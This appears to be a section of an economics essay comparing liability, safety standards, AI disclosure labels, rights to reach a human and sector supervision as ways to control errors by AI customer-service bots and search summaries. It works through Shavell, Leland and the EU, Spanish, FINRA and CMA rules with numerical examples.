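A court can act only after somebody has suffered harm, and the investigations of Pieces and Workado started from a suspicious number in an advertisement. Without waiting for either, a legislature can order firms to test, label or staff their assistants in a certain way, and fine those that disobey. Whether this works better than making firms pay afterwards depends on the assistant and the kind of error.

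### Four tests for choosing a rule

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things to compare:

- Who knows more about the risk? If the firm does, liability has an advantage, because it leaves the firm to decide how careful to be.
- Can the firm pay? A start-up with $2 million that could do $10 million of harm has only $2 million to lose, so the threat of damages won't make it careful enough.
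- Would the firm escape a lawsuit? If victims rarely sue, it has little reason to take care.
- What does each system cost to run? Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that liability costs money only when harm occurs, while a regulator generally has expenses either way.

Google knows far more than any agency about what medical questions people ask and how its search summaries answer them, and it could pay for almost any injury. Both facts favour liability over regulation. But someone who takes a wrong dose because of a summary may blame the illness, and the summary may have changed by the time anyone looks. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives health risks as an example of harm that victims may not sue over, because it is hard to trace or widely spread. Regulation could also be fairly cheap, because a few search engines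 write most of the summaries and an agency could put the same thousand medical questions to each of them every month.

A retailer is unlikely to be sued over a $150 refund that its bot wrongly refuses, because suing would cost the customer more than she lost. In one of Shavell's examples, the same obstacle leads a firm not to prevent a certain harm, even though prevention would cost only a hundredth as much as the harm. The retailer can usually pay for the harm and knows its own policy best, and inspecting every retailer would be expensive. An authority could instead sample chats and follow up complaints, which would let it punish many small wrongs at once.

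A bank's assistant can cause larger losses, and statements and transcripts make those losses easier to trace, so more customers can sue. Most banks can pay damages, though a small broker might not be able to. The bank knows its customers, but its supervisor sees failures at many banks and already has examiners who visit them. Extra rules therefore cost little to enforce, and there is a good case for using them alongside liability.

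### One standard for firms that differ

In Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm its own errors do, but the regulator knows only the average and must set one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the riskier ones. Under liability, each firm adjusts its care to its own risk, but it takes too little if it expects to pay for only part of the harm.

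Suppose an error by a shop's assistant does $4 of harm and an error by a pharmacy's does $196. A firm that spends *x* dollars checking a hundred answers leaves 1/*x* errors. If each error does *H* dollars of harm, the total cost of checking and harm is *x* + *H*/*x*. This is lowest when *x* = √*H*, which is $2 for the shop and $14 for the pharmacy. A regulator who knows only that the average error does $100 of harm would make both spend $10. The table shows the two firms' combined cost of checking and harm when each gives a hundred answers.

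| Share of the harm each firm pays for | Liability alone | One standard alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $32 | $40 | $32 |
| 25% | $40 | $40 | $39 |
| 11% | $54 | $40 | $40 |

In the middle row, the best combination is a standard of only $2, because liability already makes the pharmacy spend $7. Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best, with a laxer standard than regulation alone would need. If firms pay for very little of the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard. This happens in the last row, which uses the 11 percent share of harm that the firm in the worked example bears.

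A regulator who could tell the pharmacy from the shop would require the pharmacy to spend $14 on checking and the shop to spend $2, and would reach $32 without any lawsuits. This is the main economic argument for separate rules in health and finance.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make a different case for setting rules in advance. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of a wrong verdict discourages useful activity. The two German rulings on search summaries, four days apart, show how unpredictable courts can be. Suppose a careful assistant would earn a hotel $20,000 a year and save its guests $30,000 worth of waiting. If the hotel fears a 5 percent chance of a mistaken $500,000 judgment, its expected loss is $25,000, which is more than it would earn, so it doesn't deploy the assistant. A safety standard could solve this if compliance protected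 the hotel from lawsuits, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend such protection in some situations. But it would leave customers without compensation whenever a compliant assistant misled them, and it would end the extra care that liability produces in Shavell's model.

### What a minimum standard gains and costs

A minimum quality standard bars firms from selling anything below a set level of quality. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland (1979) found that such standards help some, but not all, markets where good sellers leave because buyers can't judge quality.

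In the earlier "lemons" example, an accurate assistant cost $8 a month to run and an inaccurate one cost $2, and only the inaccurate kind survived. Suppose competition holds the price of the inaccurate assistant at $2, and all 100 customers value it at $4. The 60 professionals among them would value an accurate assistant at $14, and the 40 casual users would value it at $5. Without a standard, each customer buys the inaccurate assistant and gains $2, for a total of $200.

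If the law bans the inaccurate kind, the price rises to $8. The professionals gain $6 each, or $360 in all, but the 40 casual users stop buying and lose a cheap service they wanted. The ban is still worthwhile overall. With only 30 professionals, the gain would be $180 and the ban would do more harm than good. Shapiro finds that even the best standard generally excludes some products that some consumers would like to buy.

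A label that everyone trusted and understood would serve both groups, for a total gain of $440. Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than licensing, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. The case for a legal minimum is therefore strongest where labels don't work.

A minimum standard can also make reputation work better by limiting how much a firm can save by cheating. In the earlier example of Shapiro's theory, an unchecked answer cost $1 to produce and a checked one $2, and a one-in-ten chance of discovery pushed the price of a checked answer to $3. If the law bans answers that cost less than $1.50 to produce, cheating saves half as much and the price falls to $2.50.

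Standards can protect established firms too. Leland found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Even a sensible standard can favour large firms, which spread the fixed cost of testing over more customers. Metzger, who reworked Leland's analysis in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, concluded that buyers' inability to observe quality does not by itself justify a standard.

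### The trouble with one error limit

A law that capped an assistant's error rate at 5 percent would be too strict for some questions and too loose for others. If a correct answer is worth *B* to the user and a wrong one does *H* of harm, answering is better than saying nothing as long as the error rate is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a correct opening time is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $3, the limit is 25 percent. If a correct drug dose is worth $5 and a wrong one costs $495, the limit is 1 percent.

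A 5 percent cap would therefore ban an assistant that gets 10 percent of opening times wrong, although its answers are worth 60 cents each on average. It would allow one that gets 4 percent of doses wrong, although each answer costs users $15 on average. A cap on the overall error rate would be even worse. If people ask about a hundred opening times for every dose, an assistant could get 2 percent of the opening times and every dose wrong, and its overall error rate would be only 3 percent.

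As with a certificate, a firm can meet a strict limit on errors by having its assistant refuse more questions. A 1 percent limit for questions about doses makes sense if people who get no answer ask a pharmacist. If they turn to an internet forum that is wrong a fifth of the time, they are about $85 worse off on average than with an assistant that is wrong 3 percent of the time. A regulator would therefore have to set separate limits for different kinds of question, count refusals, and know what people do after a refusal.

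Few lawmakers have tried to set such limits. The firm deploys an assistant if *s* > Δ*e* × *d* × (*qM* + *rH*), and most rules for assistants change some part of that decision other than accuracy.

### Telling users that they face an AI

The EU's AI Act has required firms to identify their chatbots since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's official edition of *Article 50*, providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The standards body BSI reports that the Commission wants this exception read narrowly.

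The duty covers ordinary companies as well as AI developers. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a company as a provider if it builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name. Firms that break the transparency rules risk a fine of 3 percent of global turnover, according to the lawyer Komsitsky (2026).

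At best, this rule raises *d*, because a customer who knows she is talking to a machine may check its answers. Cursor's support bot "Sam" would have had to identify itself to European customers, who might then have doubted the policy it had invented sooner. But the duty is only four months old, and the experience with search summaries isn't encouraging. The Pew researchers found that people clicked a source cited in Google's overviews on about 1 percent of visits, even though the overviews were already labelled as AI. A label also doesn't show users how often the assistant is wrong.

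Article 50 gives publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest a stronger incentive to check it. They must disclose that an AI wrote the text unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A firm that dislikes the label can avoid it by meeting those conditions, and the review should reduce errors. Support bots have no such exemption, and a search engine can hardly have a person review each summary before it appears.

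### A right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 goes further by banning firms from using automated systems as their only form of customer service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. On average, firms must answer 95 percent of these requests in under three minutes, and a dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor.

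The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, along with large companies in other industries. Banks and phone companies mainly follow the rules of their own sectors. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, but firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply (KPMG, 2026), so nobody can measure its effect yet.

In theory it should help most with wrongly refused refunds. In the earlier example, a convincing false refusal made all 1,000 customers give up, because reaching a manager took $30 worth of trouble. If talking to a person takes only $5 worth of time, customers who are still 20 percent sure of their case pursue every claim above $25, and only 250 give up. But a customer who fully believes the refusal still doesn't ask for a person.

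Other parts of the law deal with that problem. A firm that rejects a complaint must give full and specific reasons and tell the customer about ways to settle the dispute out of court. It must also give her a record of her complaint if she asks. These duties make a false refusal easier to recognise and challenge, so they raise *d* and *r*.

The right to a person also lowers *s*, because the firm has to keep more staff. If an assistant that used to resolve 75 percent of contacts resolves only 55 percent, the saving in the worked example falls from $5 to $3.40 a contact. The firm would still keep the assistant, because $3.40 is far more than the 83 cents that errors cost it.

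Firms must measure their service every year, pay for an independent audit and publish both. But the law's quality levels mostly concern access and speed, and none limits the share of wrong answers.

In July 2025, two US senators introduced a comparable bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would require firms to disclose their use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The experiment at Taobao suggests that a right to reach a person is more useful if it applies from the first message than if it begins after several failed answers. Staff there fixed the AI's technical failures but did badly once a customer was frustrated.

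### Duties in finance and health

Financial supervisors can act on the error rate directly, because they can examine how a firm tests its assistant. For example, FINRA oversees American brokerage firms, and its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. These include Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms test their systems for accuracy, store prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used, and have people check the output.

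Stored answers are most useful for finding errors that customers miss. If customers notice 30 percent of errors, an examiner who reads a sample of transcripts can find some of the other 70 percent. Records of the model version also help a firm or an examiner trace a sudden rise in errors to an update.

These are suggestions. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* notes that the document creates no new rules, although FINRA's 2026 examinations will follow its themes. FINRA also observed that firms had started mainly with internal uses, especially summarising documents. Supervision may have made them cautious about letting AI talk to customers, but saving staff time on paperwork would appeal to them even without it.

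The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned banks in June 2023 that a chatbot may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right, such as the right to dispute a charge. But rules protecting such rights are only as effective as their enforcement, and the bureau cut back its work sharply in 2025.

Since January 2025, a California law has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to disclose that use and explain how to reach a person. A clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The law applies to health providers, so it doesn't cover a search engine that answers a patient's clinical question. Sector rules often have this gap because they apply to types of firm rather than types of question.

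### Consumer law that already applies

Most retailers have no sector supervisor, but general consumer law covers them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business must give accurate answers about prices, products and customers' rights, and must not make those rights difficult to use. The CMA also tells firms to have experienced staff regularly review how the agent handles refunds, and to fix problems quickly.

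Although the CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the law behind it is. A 2024 act lets the CMA itself fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?*.

A fine of that size can give a firm reason to hire a reviewer when small claims do not. In the worked example, hiring a reviewer would leave the firm 34 cents worse off per contact, or $340,000 a year with a million contacts. For a firm with a turnover of $100 million, the maximum fine is $10 million, so the reviewer would pay for itself by removing a 3.4 percent yearly chance of that fine. No customer has to notice the error or sue, because the authority can pose as a customer or demand transcripts.

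Direct regulation is limited because an authority can investigate only a few firms. If it fines one retailer in a thousand each year, even a $10 million fine adds only $10,000 to a retailer's expected annual cost of leaving its assistant unchecked.

### A switch for AI summaries

Search users can't ask for a person instead, but the law could give them a right to turn off AI summaries. Neither Article 50 nor the Spanish law does this. To avoid Google's summaries altogether, users have to switch search engines or install an extension.

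A switch would make it easier for a user to leave the assistant without leaving Google. Google would then lose only *s*, the extra revenue from its answers to her, instead of *M*, all its future profit from her. This penalty is weak, although Google would face it more often if more people were willing to use the switch. Users who dislike summaries or have caught an error are the most likely to turn them off, while those who have been misled without noticing would leave them on. A switch also wouldn't help a company like Wolf River, which lost contracts because other people believed a summary.

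The switch's effect would depend largely on its default setting. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34 percent of people never reconsider their default search engine. If summaries were on by default, as many people never touched the switch, and half of the others preferred plain links, only a third of users would turn summaries off. A rule could instead make the summary appear only when a user asks for it. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that this would do users little harm, since participants who didn't see summaries were just as satisfied with Google. The rule would probably also send more visits to publishers. Some people would lose a few seconds on each search, which the satisfaction ratings might not show.

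### Which instrument fits which case?

The table applies these arguments to typical errors. It lists voluntary certification where buyers can choose in advance, and defamation law where the victim isn't a user.

| Error | Do victims detect it? | Can they leave? | Harm | Victim | Best instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening time in a search summary | Usually | Easily, but few do | Small | User | Reputation, with an off switch | Most users keep the default |
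| Wrong drug dose in a search summary | Rarely | Easily, but few do | Large | User | Safety standard for health questions, with regular public tests | More refusals, which may send people to worse sources |
| Refund wrongly promised | Usually, when they claim | Not for this claim | Small or moderate | Customer | Liability | Many claims are too small to pursue |
| Refund wrongly refused | Rarely | Not for this claim | Small each, large in total | Customer | Right to a person, with fines under consumer law | Some customers never ask, and authorities check few firms |
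| Bank's assistant misstates a right or fee | Sometimes | With effort | Moderate or large | Customer | Sector supervision together with liability | Depends on active examiners and burdens small firms |
| Vendor's bot fails a company's own tests | Yes, before buying | Easily, before signing | Moderate | Business buyer | Contract terms and certification | Buyers may not test for errors that save them money |
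| False claim about a person or business | Late or never | They aren't users | Large | Third party | Defamation law | Victims often can't find or prove the harm |
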